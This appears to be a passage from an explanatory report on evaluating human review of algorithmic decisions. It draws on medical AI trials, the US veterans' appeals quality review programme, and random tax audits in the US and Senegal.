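To hide the source, the team displayed the AI's tracing of a single heartbeat in the hospital's ordinary reporting software, although the AI could have traced every beat. After each scan, the cardiologists guessed who had made the tracing. They were right for 32.3% of scans, wrong for 24.2% and unsure about the rest. Bang's blinding index subtracts the wrong guesses from the right ones and divides by the number of scans in the arm:

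AI arm: (557 − 427) / 1,740 ≈ 0.075

Sonographer arm: (573 − 418) / 1,755 ≈ 0.088

(The article's text gives these two values for the opposite arms, but its counts produce this order.) Zero means perfect blinding, and researchers usually regard anything between −0.2 and 0.2 as good. But every "unsure" answer pulls the index toward zero, which can make blinding look better than it was. When the cardiologists guessed, they were right 57% of the time, which is hard to attribute to chance over 1,975 guesses.

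The cardiologists mostly couldn't tell the arms apart, so they reviewed both with about the same suspicion and care. This matters because people's judgements tend to stay close to the first number they see, an effect called anchoring. In the AI arm, the final figure differed from the draft by an average of 2.8 points, but from another cardiologist's 2019 report on the same scan by 6.3 points. In the sonographer arm, the differences were 3.8 and 7.2 points. If the cardiologists had known which drafts came from a machine, they might have deferred to those more, and the lower rate of changes in the AI arm could have reflected deference instead of better tracings.

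But a hospital that adopts the software will presumably tell its cardiologists, and the trial can't show how often they would then overrule it. The guesses of the trial's cardiologists provide a hint. The table gives their average change to the draft, in points of ejection fraction.

| Cardiologist's guess | AI's drafts | Sonographers' drafts |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.64 | 3.82 |
| Sonographer | 3.38 | 4.00 |
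| Unsure | 1.85 | 3.56 |

For drafts from the same source, the cardiologists' corrections differed little whether they suspected a machine or a person. This is weak evidence that they would treat a draft labelled as machine-made the same way, because suspecting a machine is different from being told. They also recorded each guess only after finishing the scan, so an odd-looking tracing could have prompted both the guess and the correction.

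The trial also had no record of the true ejection fraction, so no one can calculate how many errors the reviewers caught in either arm. The AI's drafts led to final figures closer to the 2019 reports, which supports the view that its drafts were better.

### When the decision will affect a patient

The Los Angeles scans were old, and the patients already had their reports. A radiotherapy study suggests that doctors may judge differently when a patient's treatment depends on their answer.

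Ridley's *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?* describes a study that McIntosh and colleagues ran at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto. For each prostate cancer case, an algorithm made one treatment plan and human specialists made another. Radiation oncologists rated both plans and chose one, without being told which was which. In the first phase, they judged 50 past cases as a simulation. In the second, patients received the plans the oncologists chose.

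| | Simulation | Real treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's plan chosen | 83% | 61% |
| Machine's plan rated acceptable | 92% | 86% |

The oncologists still found most of the machine's plans acceptable but preferred them less often. If the second phase also had about 50 cases, as the published averages suggest, the margin of error is roughly 17 points on the change in preference and 12 on the change in acceptability. The change in acceptability could easily be chance.

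McIntosh and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a change in how treating doctors perceived the machine's plans. The University of Toronto (2021) likewise reported that preferences changed once the chosen plan would treat the patient. This is a little puzzling because the study was blinded, and doctors who don't know which plan came from the machine can't reject it for that reason. Perhaps the oncologists recognized the machine's style, or perhaps responsibility for a real patient made them prefer plans that looked familiar. The two phases also covered different patients, and nobody randomized which cases were real.

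Whatever the reason, the simulation overstated how often doctors would choose the machine's plans. It's less clear whether the doctors made worse choices in the clinic. The review *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Prostate Cancer* calls the machine's plans quantitatively superior, but the treating doctor may have known something that wasn't measured.

Laboratory conditions can also make reviewers look worse than they are. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine radiologists reread mammograms they had once read in the clinic, mixed with others they hadn't seen. They had made significantly better decisions in the clinic and had differed less from one another there. A laboratory study of human review might therefore understate how many errors reviewers catch. The laboratory sets contained an unusually high share of cancers, so the study can't separate the effect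 of low stakes from that of an unusual caseload.

### Trying harder for the researchers

People may work more carefully when they know that someone is studying them, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Much of the effect cancels out when people work in both arms of a trial and all try equally hard. But a trial that compares human review with automated-only processing has people in only one arm, and observation doesn't change how the software performs. Observation would therefore tend to make human review look more useful than it will be after the trial ends.

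Colonoscopy trials are the best place to look for such an effect. In these trials, doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while software marks suspicious spots on the video. The trials usually measure the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* describes a meta-analysis of 44 randomized trials in which the software raised this share from 36.7% to 44.7%. In nearly all such trials, the doctors knew when the software was on. Harsh Patel's team, quoted by the medical news site MDedge, described psychological pressure on trial doctors to show that the software helps.

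Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid the pressure that knowing about a trial can put on doctors. For *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance*, they introduced polyp-detection software in one outpatient unit of Stanford's health system for three months. They gave the doctors only standard training and didn't tell them the expected result. The doctors used the software in 97% of eligible procedures and found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations, compared with 41.8% before it was introduced.

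The sharp contrast that Ladabaum and colleagues draw between their result at Stanford and those of the randomized trials may be smaller than it looks. After they adjusted for changes at five other units, the odds of finding an adenoma were 1.14 times as high with the software as without it (95% interval 0.83 to 1.56). The pooled trial result corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.39, well inside that interval, so the software could have worked as well at Stanford as in the trials without the study detecting it.

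Some randomized trials also found little difference. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* reported detection rates of 38.4% with the software and 37.7% without it, and *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* reported 34.5% and 32.9%. Being observed in a trial evidently isn't enough to guarantee a large gain.

In a much larger study set in routine practice, the US veterans' health service equipped randomly selected facilities with the software (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*). According to AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, the study covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies, and adenoma detection rose by 4 percentage points at equipped facilities and fell slightly at the others.

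The study found about half the gain seen in the pooled trials. Extra effort by trial doctors could explain some of the gap, and so could differences between the patients. Unused software could also contribute, because the study measured the effect of making the software available, and some doctors may have left it off. The software still seems to help outside closely watched trials, but by less.

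### Novelty, complacency and workload

Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial*, surveyed the 24 Stanford doctors afterwards, and 22 replied. Nearly half said the software had made them concentrate more on exposing the whole bowel lining, and 38% thought it had improved their detection rates. Some enjoyed trying to spot polyps before the software did. If this enthusiasm fades, as it probably does, a short trial would overstate the software's benefit. But some doctors also said three months had been too short to learn to use the software well, which would make a short trial understate the benefit.

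Reviewers could instead become complacent. Ladabaum and colleagues suggest that doctors might have examined the bowel less thoroughly because they felt the software would catch whatever they missed. Nobody measured whether the software had this effect, and the doctors themselves didn't agree on an explanation, though those with high detection rates were more likely than those with low rates to think it had led people to relax.

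A reviewer who comes to approve everything produces the same decisions as the automated-only pathway, but later and at greater cost. If reviewers gradually start to do this, a short trial will overstate both how many errors they catch and how many they introduce.

A lighter workload during the trial can make its results misleading, even when reviewers' attitudes stay the same. Suppose an agency has 20 clerks and 20,000 claims a month, and the trial sends 1,000 of those claims to review. Each clerk gets 50. If the agency later reviews every claim, each clerk will get 1,000. Unless the agency hires more clerks for full review or sets a realistic quota during the trial, the trial will give clerks far more time per claim than they would have in practice.

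Mammography provides some indirect evidence. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million Norwegian readings by their position in a batch. Radiologists gave fewer positive readings, both correct and mistaken, later in a batch. They may have been tired, or they may have settled into a stricter standard. The study did not randomize batch length, and a long batch differs from a permanently heavy caseload.

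Reviewers who almost never see an error may stop expecting one, so a study that adds errors to the caseload could overstate how often reviewers catch errors in ordinary work. The laboratory mammography study doesn't settle this, since its radiologists did worse on sets with extra cancers. Trials can also give reviewers too few cases. In the trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, the median number of decisions per person was 28. If an algorithm errs in 2% of cases, about 57% of reviewers with 28 cases would never see an error (0.98<sup>28</sup> ≈ 0.57). Such a trial could hardly show how reviewers behave after years of mostly correct output.

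### Separating a first impression from a habit

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that distinguish how an algorithm's advice affects decision-makers at first from how it affects them once they are used to it. Let *Y*<sub>t</sub>(past, now) be the average outcome of decisions at time *t*. "Past" is 1 if the decision-makers had advice on every earlier case and 0 if they had it on none, and "now" is 1 if they have it on the current case.

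| Effect | Question | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Global | What if people always had advice, instead of never? | *Y*<sub>t</sub>(1, 1) − *Y*<sub>t</sub>(0, 0) |
| Immediate | What if people got advice for the first time now? | *Y*<sub>t</sub>(0, 1) − *Y*<sub>t</sub>(0, 0) |
| Habituation | How do people used to advice differ from people new to it, when both have it? | *Y*<sub>t</sub>(1, 1) − *Y*<sub>t</sub>(0, 1) |
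| Skilling | How do people who have just lost advice differ from people who never had it? | *Y*<sub>t</sub>(1, 0) − *Y*<sub>t</sub>(0, 0) |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A negative skilling effect, often called deskilling, means that people have become worse at working alone.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "double wedge" to estimate all four. An ordinary stepped-wedge trial staggers only the start of a new process. The double wedge randomly assigns people to have advice throughout, never have it, start having it at staggered times, or stop having it at staggered times. In any month, researchers can compare people with different histories who are working under the same conditions.

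For example, suppose benefits clerks in such a trial correctly decide the following numbers of claims in month 6 (the figures are invented).

| Clerks | Months 1–5 | Month 6 | Correct per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never have advice | No advice | No advice | 900 |
| Start in month 6 | No advice | Advice | 940 |
| Always have advice | Advice | Advice | 925 |
| Stop in month 6 | Advice | No advice | 890 |

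The immediate effect is 40 more correct decisions, but habituation reduces this by 15, so the global effect is 25. The skilling effect is −10. An agency that tested the advice for a day would expect 40 more correct decisions but eventually get only 25 more.

In a trial where the same clerks saw advice on a random half of their claims, the estimate would match neither number. Suppose the clerks' habits end up halfway between those of clerks who always have advice and those of clerks who never do. They would get 932.5 claims right with advice and 895 without it, a difference of 37.5. This estimate is too high because the clerks are only half habituated and because their unassisted work has deteriorated a little.

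The bias can also go the other way. Wang and Baiocchi build on Raji and Liu's models of how people adapt, and in one version people grow more inclined to agree with the algorithm whether or not it is right. In a long trial that randomizes cases, the estimate then falls short of the global effect by

(1 − *p*)(2μ − 1)β

where *p* is the share of cases with advice, μ is the share of the algorithm's recommendations that are correct, and β is how much constant exposure raises agreement. With *p* = 0.5, μ = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the shortfall is 8 percentage points. Growing deference raises accuracy in this model, because the algorithm is usually right. Yet these people would also catch fewer of its errors, so overall accuracy could rise while reviewer error capture fell.

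The double wedge needs a larger sample than a simple two-group trial. Wang and Baiocchi derive the allocation that minimizes the worst-case total error across the four effects. For 100 clerks and two periods, their formula assigns about 31 to the group that never has advice, 25 to the group that always has it, 25 to the group that starts in the second period and 18 to the group that stops then. The never-assisted group is the largest because three of the four comparisons use it. In the second period, only about 57 of the 100 clerks contribute to the global effect, compared with all 100 in a trial that simply gives half of them advice.

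In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing deference, the double wedge estimated the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomization only with at least about 175 decision-makers when β was 0.2, or about 3,700 when β was 0.05. The median trial in their review had 89. Many trials are therefore too small for the double wedge to improve that estimate, although case-by-case randomization doesn't provide a straightforward estimate of the other three effects, however large the trial is.

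All 274 trials in the review exposed at least some people to an algorithm repeatedly, but only 51 dealt with changing behaviour. Three-quarters of the trials took place in laboratories or used written scenarios.

The framework needs some adjustment for trials that compare review with no review, because the automated-only arm has no reviewers. New and experienced reviewers can each be compared with the same unreviewed output, and the difference between the two comparisons is the habituation effect. An agency could estimate this effect by randomly assigning clerks to start reviewing in different months. The skilling effect would matter if the agency needed reviewers to decide claims without the algorithm, for instance during an outage.

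### Doctors before, during and after AI

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
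|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors, the inexperienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were about the same after AI as before it (odds ratio 1.03, 95% interval 0.79 to 1.34). Without that adjustment, they seem to have kept more than half of their improvement, mostly because three of the seven, all with below-average detection rates to begin with, did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

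For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12, so a modest loss of skill is possible. The interval just excludes a decline as steep as the one among the Polish endoscopists after their clinics adopted AI, although the two studies counted different growths. Every doctor in the Norwegian study went through the phases in the same order, and every group had AI at some point. The inexperienced doctors would presumably have improved with practice anyway, which could have hidden some deskilling. A double wedge would have included colleagues without AI to compare them with.

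### Blinding, waiting and hiding

Blinding is the best protection against reviewers who favour one arm, but it requires reviewers to see something similar in both. He and colleagues could meet this requirement by swapping a machine's tracing for a sonographer's, but a clerk will always know whether a claim has reached her for review. Where reviewers have AI in only one arm, researchers can give the other arm a sham. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* reports that one colonoscopy trial did this. Reviewers then don't know whether the advice in front of them is genuine, and they may trust it less than they would in ordinary use. Blinding also removes the reviewer's knowledge that a machine went first, which is part of what an agency would be introducing.

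A long run-in period, in which reviewers use the system before measurement begins, lets the novelty wear off. Wang and Baiocchi recommend realistic training before people handle real cases if the advice does harm at first. A run-in takes time, and the trial can no longer estimate the immediate effect, which the agency's first claimants will experience. It also gives reviewers who work in both arms habits to carry into the control arm, as in EDITH. It does little to reduce the effect of being observed, unless people forget that anyone is watching.

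Hidden monitoring keeps reviewers from reacting to being observed. The lenders in the slider experiment didn't know they were part of a study, and neither did the Stanford doctors at units without the software. Ladabaum and colleagues took their results from records the hospital already kept for quality control. The doctors with the software did know about the trial period, since small signs on their monitors reminded them to consider turning it on.

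Hiding a trial from reviewers limits what researchers can ask them. Watkins and colleagues surveyed the doctors only after the trial, to avoid influencing them, and so had to rely on the doctors' memory of what they had thought beforehand. Staff also can't agree to or refuse a trial they don't know about. If researchers use routine records instead, they get only what the organization already measures. At a benefits agency, hidden monitoring would work best if someone already reworked a random sample of finished claims, because the clerks would then have no particular reason to work differently during the trial.

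## Random quality review of veterans' benefit decisions

For more than a decade, the US Board of Veterans' Appeals sent a random 5–10% of its draft decisions to a separate team of attorneys, who checked them before release. The attorneys were reviewing the work of judges, not an algorithm, but the programme is still informative because the Board randomized review itself on a mass scale. In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) compared reviewed decisions with the rest, using records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016, and found that review had no appreciable effect on how many decisions veterans appealed or how many the court sent back.

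### From draft to memo

The Board hears appeals from veterans who disagree with the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) about their benefits, mostly disability compensation. According to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019), about 90 judges historically decided some 50,000 cases a year. Veterans who are still dissatisfied can appeal to the independent Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. The court can uphold the decision, reverse it or remand it (send it back to the Board for more work).

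The review programme began in 1998 to measure the accuracy of decisions and to reduce remands. In the SIEPR opinion piece *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, Daniel Ho and David Marcus write that the reviewers looked for the kinds of error that lead the court to reverse or remand. When the reviewers found one, they wrote the judge a memo suggesting a correction, and the judge could change the draft before it went out.

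The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later examined a more recent version of the programme. Curda (2023) reports in GAO's testimony, *VA Disability Benefits*, that attorneys work through checklists and look only for errors that the Board calls "undebatable". A majority of the team and its chief must agree before a memo goes to the judge, who can accept the correction, ask for reconsideration or ignore the memo. The Board doesn't track whether judges fix the errors, so its records can't show how many errors the reviews correct.

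In 2002, GAO reported weaknesses in how the Board selected decisions for review, and its *VA Disability Benefits* (2005) followed up on what had changed. If selection was not fully random in the study's early years, comparisons from those years are less reliable than later ones.

### How small an effect the study could have missed

Ho and colleagues call their estimates precise. A rough calculation shows what that could mean for a study of this size. In Curda's testimony, the Board says that veterans appeal fewer than 8% of its decisions, and GAO finds that the court remands about 80% of appeals. If the same rates had applied in 2003–16, about 6.4% of all decisions would have come back from the court. With 5% of 600,000 cases reviewed, the 95% margin of error on the difference between reviewed and unreviewed cases would be

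1.96 × √[0.064 × 0.936 × (1/30,000 + 1/570,000)] ≈ 0.0028

or about 0.3 percentage points. A study with that margin would almost certainly detect a programme that prevented one remand in ten.

The result is stronger evidence that the programme as a whole achieved little than that its memos were useless. The Board reported accuracy rates of 91–95%, so the reviewers recorded errors in only 5–9% of the drafts they checked. Suppose they recorded errors in 7%, and those drafts would otherwise have come back from the court at the average rate. If the memos prevented half of those remands, the remand rate among all reviewed drafts would fall by only 0.2 points, which is within the margin of error. The conclusion holds even though drafts with recorded errors were probably more likely than average to come back, which would make an effect easier to detect.

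### Accuracy as the Board counted it

The Board's accuracy rate is the share of reviewed drafts in which the reviewers record no error. In fiscal year 2022, they recorded errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts from the newer of the Board's two appeals systems, an accuracy rate of 91.9%. A judge can correct a draft after reviewers record an error, but each recorded error also lowers the accuracy rate that the Board reports to Congress.

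Ho and colleagues concluded from internal records that this conflict probably explains why review had no effect, and that the programme was ineffective "likely by design". *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a companion article by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, argues that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress.

The best evidence that the reviewers applied a lenient standard is that they identified inadequate explanations at one-sixth the rate the court did in the same decisions. Because the decisions were the same, a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap. VA's general counsel also questioned the accuracy rates in 2010 because the court was remanding so many cases. David Ames, a co-author of the study who had run the review office, told Stanford News that he had come to suspect its work was not benefiting veterans.

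When veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as error-free, the court still sent back nearly three-quarters of them. But if veterans appealed only 8% of the passed decisions, the remands would amount to about 6% of all passed decisions, which is compatible with an accuracy rate of 94%. This doesn't confirm that rate, since nobody knows how many errors there were in the decisions that veterans didn't appeal.

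Random selection supports the finding that review had little effect, but it can't establish the reason, because nobody randomized the reviewers' standard. The Board may have had another motive for leniency, since officials told Curda that reviewers look only for undebatable errors because they must respect judges' discretion. To separate the effect of a lenient standard from other causes, the Board could ask reviewers to check a random half of the selected drafts against the court's standard and leave those results out of the accuracy rate.

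Random sampling was also better suited to estimating accuracy than to correcting errors. If reviewers see 5% of drafts, even perfect correction leaves about 95% of the errors in place. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022) describes other options, including selecting cases with particular characteristics and reviewing every case.

### Improvements that remands would not show

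The Board disputes that remands measure error. Its vice chairman, Kenneth Arnold, argued in *Examining the VA Appeals Process* (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, 2024) that most remands work like settlements between lawyers. He said that 78% of appeals go back to the Board without a court judge seeing them, usually for more explanation, and that the court reverses only one or two dozen decisions a year.

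Zachary Stolz, whose law firm represents veterans, answered that in those settlements VA's own attorneys agree that the Board made an error. He added that in the appeals that judges decided on the merits in fiscal year 2022, the court upheld 411 Board decisions and set aside about 1,120 at least in part. Both men have an interest in the answer, but Stolz's figures suggest that settlements alone don't explain the remands.

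Remands could still be a poor measure of what review achieved. If a good lawyer can find an inadequate explanation in almost any denial, better decisions may be remanded about as often as worse ones. Remands also miss mistaken grants, because veterans don't appeal them. If a memo led a judge to change a mistaken grant to a correct denial, accuracy would improve but the number of appeals might rise.

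Some errors are also hard to see in the file. VA has a legal duty to help veterans collect evidence, but a reviewer who compares a draft with the file may not notice that a medical record is missing. This could explain some of the remands that reviewers failed to prevent, but probably not most. In the later years Curda examined, about three-quarters of the reasons for remand concerned the Board's explanation of its decision, which reviewers can read in the draft.

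### Errors that the chance of review prevents

Random review might also have led judges to take more care over every draft, since they didn't know which ones the Board would select. Stanford News describes the programme as meant to deter errors as well as catch them. If it did deter errors, the unreviewed drafts improved too, and comparing them with reviewed drafts would not measure that benefit.

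Suppose judges would make errors in 20% of drafts without the programme, the chance of review lowers this to 16%, and the reviewers then correct nothing. Reviewed and unreviewed decisions would both have an error rate of 16%, so comparing them would show no effect, even though the programme had prevented 400 errors in every 10,000 decisions.

More generally, let *d* be the fall in the error rate because judges take more care, *c* the further fall in reviewed drafts because reviewers correct them, and *s* the share of drafts reviewed. Then

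difference between unreviewed and reviewed drafts = *c*

total reduction in the Board's error rate = *d* + *sc*

When *s* is 5%, even weak deterrence can matter more than correction. Preventing 1% of errors in all drafts does as much good as correcting 20% of the errors in the drafts selected for review. A comparison within the programme measures *c*, the pathway effect of selecting a draft, but an agency deciding whether to keep the programme also needs to know *d*.

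Deterrence at the Board was probably weak, however. At a 5% review rate, with 50,000 cases a year and 90 judges, reviewers would have checked about 28 of each judge's drafts a year. If they recorded errors in 5–9% of those drafts, a typical judge would have received one to three memos a year. Judges had little reason to improve explanations that reviewers rarely criticized. They also had little time to do so, since by 2019, according to SIEPR, a judge had to decide 25–30 cases a week, and a typical case had thousands of pages of exhibits.

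Judges can also learn from errors that reviewers find in other people's drafts. In the version of the programme Curda describes, all judges and attorneys receive a monthly digest of errors, and the review office runs training on common ones. Any resulting improvement would affect reviewed and unreviewed drafts alike, so comparing the two wouldn't detect it either. The study can't measure these shared benefits by comparing years with and without review, because its data begin five years after the programme did.

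### Varying the chance of review

To measure deterrence, an agency has to tell people beforehand whether they face review, as in the tennis example. It could randomly split the judges into two equal groups, then tell one group that reviewers will check none of their drafts and the other that reviewers will check a random quarter of them. The error rates in the table are invented.

| | No review | One draft in four reviewed |
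|---|---|---|
| Errors in unreviewed drafts | 20% | 16% |
| Errors in reviewed drafts, after correction | – | 12% |
| Errors in all drafts | 20% | 15% |

Among unreviewed drafts, the error rate is 4 percentage points lower for judges who face review than for judges who don't, which is the deterrent effect. The comparison is fair because judges were randomly assigned to the two groups and drafts were randomly selected for review. Among judges who face review, correction lowers the error rate of reviewed drafts by another 4 points. Only a quarter of their drafts are reviewed, so correction lowers their overall error rate by 1 point, and the two effects together lower it by 5.

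The agency would also need a better measure of error than appeals. Independent attorneys could rework a random sample of finished decisions from both groups, without knowing which group each came from. The judges should not receive the results during the trial, because the rework would then become a form of review.

With only about 90 judges, the trial might not detect deterrence. If the attorneys reworked 50 unreviewed drafts per judge and the correlation between decisions by the same judge was 0.01, the margin of error on the deterrent effect would be about 2.7 points. With a correlation of 0.05, it would be 4.2 points, too wide to distinguish the 4-point effect in the example from zero. The higher correlation may be realistic, because several people told Curda that judges at the Board are inconsistent with one another.

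The agency could measure the effect more precisely by switching each judge between the two review rates, with notice, in randomly chosen periods. However, habits formed under frequent review could carry over and hide part of the effect. An agency with many offices could randomize whole offices to limit what judges in different groups learn from one another.

It would be simpler to tell judges at the start of each case whether reviewers will check it. But a judge with a weekly quota might then spend longer on the cases marked for review and rush the others. The difference in error rates between the two groups would include errors the programme caused in the unreviewed cases, and the agency might mistake a shift of effort for an improvement.

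If software checks every draft decision, there are no unchecked drafts to compare with the checked ones. According to The Regulatory Review, the US Social Security Administration has a tool that flags more than 30 types of possible error before a decision goes out. An agency with such a tool could measure its effect by withholding it from randomly chosen judges, who would have to know that they were working without it.

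Deterrence also matters less when reviewers check an algorithm, because the chance of a check doesn't change the software's output. But it can still affect the information people supply, which is one reason tax and benefit agencies audit some taxpayers and claimants at random.

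## Random audits as tests of how tax and benefit agencies select cases

Random audits can deter misreporting and show an agency what it misses when it chooses cases in other ways. Tax and benefit agencies can examine only a small share of returns and claims, so many use a computer model to score each one for risk and send those with the highest scores to human examiners. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has historically used a model that predicts whether a taxpayer has misreported, according to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022). Budget cuts reduced the share of individual returns the IRS audited from 1% in 2010 to 0.5% in 2016.

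Examiners' results show how often the selected returns were wrong, but not how many low-scoring returns were wrong, because nobody examined those. This is the selective labels problem again, and having human examiners check a random sample of unselected returns can solve much of it.

### What 40 wrong returns can show

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 returns. An algorithm selects 2,000, and examiners find that 1,200 of them are wrong. The agency also audits a random 1,000 of the 98,000 unselected returns and finds 40 wrong. Four percent of 98,000 is 3,920, so the algorithm's share of all wrong returns is

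1,200 / (1,200 + 3,920) ≈ 23%

The 60% hit rate among selected returns is of little help in estimating this share, because a different result in the random sample would change the conclusion even if the hit rate stayed the same.

| Wrong returns in the random 1,000 | Implied wrong returns missed | Share of wrong returns selected |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 490 | 71% |
| 40 | 3,920 | 23% |
| 100 | 9,800 | 11% |

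The 95% margin of error on the 4% is 1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000), or about 1.2 percentage points. The number of missed returns could therefore be from about 2,700 to 5,100, and the share selected from roughly 19% to 31%. Halving the margin would take 4,000 random audits, twice the number of returns the algorithm selected. About 3,840 of those audits would find nothing wrong, which is why agencies are tempted to cut random audits.

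Whether 23% is a good result depends on how many returns the agency can examine. If it examined 2,000, a perfect algorithm would find 39% of the wrong returns and random selection would find 2%.

Without a random sample, an agency can easily be too confident in how it selects cases. Försäkringskassan, Sweden's social insurance agency, uses a profile to choose which employers' claims for high sick-pay costs its staff examine. The agency considered the profile accurate but had not checked, according to *Ersättning för höga sjuklönekostnader* (2023), a report by the country's social insurance inspectorate. The inspectorate found the profile hard to evaluate because there were no random samples. Most of the examined claims were refused, but the most common reason was that the employer hadn't answered a request for more information, so a high refusal rate may partly reflect failure to reply.

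### Random audits of American taxpayers

The IRS runs a permanent programme of random audits, the National Research Program (NRP). It draws a stratified random sample, in which some types of return are more likely to be selected than others, but researchers know the probabilities and can correct for them. Examiners then go through each return almost line by line. From 2010 to 2014, the NRP audited about 13,500 to 15,500 returns a year. NRP audits made up about 2% of all audits for tax year 2014.

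Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, used these audits to study why the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others. The IRS doesn't record race, so they used each taxpayer's name and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the taxpayer was Black. They calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways.

The first way counts a taxpayer with a 70% probability of being Black as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This mixes the groups and tends to understate the gap in audit rates. The second fits a straight line relating audit rates to that probability. It tends to overstate the gap because names and neighbourhoods are also related to income and other factors that affect audits. North Carolina voter records, which include race, supported using the two results as lower and upper limits.

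Across 148 million tax returns for 2014, Black taxpayers faced an audit rate 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points higher than other taxpayers, or 2.9 to 4.7 times as high. Random audits helped explain this gap but weren't needed to find it, since the IRS knows whom it audited.

Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers. The IRS audited about 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants, using the lower-limit method. One possible explanation was that Black claimants underreported more tax. To test it, Elzayn and colleagues needed the audit rate among people who had underreported by similar amounts. For each racial group and each band of underreporting, that rate is

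audit rate in the band = overall audit rate × (share of audited returns in the band / share of all returns in the band)

Ordinary audits provide the share of audited Black claimants who fall into each band, but only random audits can provide the share of all Black claimants who do. For example, if 10% of audited Black claimants fell into a band but only 6% of all Black claimants did, the audit rate in that band would be their overall audit rate of 3.00% × 10/6, or 5%. In every band, the estimated audit rate was higher for Black claimants than for others.

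### Choosing which errors to look for

Elzayn and colleagues also used the random audits to simulate other ways of selecting returns. They treated the randomly audited EITC returns as the whole population, ranked them by each of four rules, and selected the top 1.45%, the actual audit rate for EITC returns. Two rules used errors that an agency could know only after an audit, and the other two used predictions from information available beforehand.

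| Selection rule | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreporting found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Largest underreported tax, known | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| Largest underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Largest overclaimed credits, known | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Largest overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |

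A rule that targets overclaimed credits selects Black claimants more often, while one that targets all underreported tax selects them less often. Credits often depend on children, and mistakes about which children a taxpayer may claim were more common on Black claimants' returns. The largest amounts of underreported tax usually came from hidden business income, and the people with the most hidden income were disproportionately non-Black.

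The IRS's main programme for auditing EITC claimants targets overclaimed credits, and the simulated rule closest to it produced almost the same gap as the real selection. This is good evidence that the choice of target matters, although the IRS keeps its own model confidential. The gap was also wider than it would have been with perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits, so prediction errors may have contributed. One possible source of error is the birth certificates the IRS uses to check eligibility, which more often lacked the father's details when a Black taxpayer claimed the child.

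The simulations are less precise than one might expect from the 148 million returns. If EITC claimants made up a fifth of the random audits, the same share as among all taxpayers, each rule selected only about 200 returns.

Changing the target would also make audits more expensive. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. Given the shares of such returns that Elzayn and colleagues report, the average cost of an audit would rise from roughly $33 to $345, but the IRS would find about $4,200 more in underreported tax per audit. This calculation ignores appeals and uncollected tax, though these would have to remove more than 90% of the extra tax to cancel the gain.

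In 2023, after an early version of the study appeared, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel acknowledged that the agency's own initial findings pointed to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. He later said the IRS would substantially reduce postal audits focused on refundable credits. Elzayn and colleagues also report that the agency planned to study whether it could audit more business income and deductions by post, which would cost less than meeting taxpayers in person.

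### Inspectors against an algorithm in Senegal

Random audits measure what a selection method misses. An agency can also compare two methods directly, as Senegal did. Tax inspectors there traditionally chose which firms to audit. Their private knowledge might help them find evasion, but choosing the firms themselves also makes it possible for them to discriminate. In *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2019) registered an experiment to test whether inspectors' judgment or risk scores were the better way to select firms.

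In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues compare audits selected by inspectors with audits selected by a transparent risk-scoring algorithm, each of which chose half of the year's audit programme. In the World Bank's version of the results, the algorithm's audits were 17 percentage points less likely to take place and detected 47% less evasion. In the version from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists, the figures are 18 points and 89%. Bachas and colleagues also found that the algorithm's audits were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. The algorithm did worse in both versions, but the evasion figures differ too much to support a precise estimate of how much worse.

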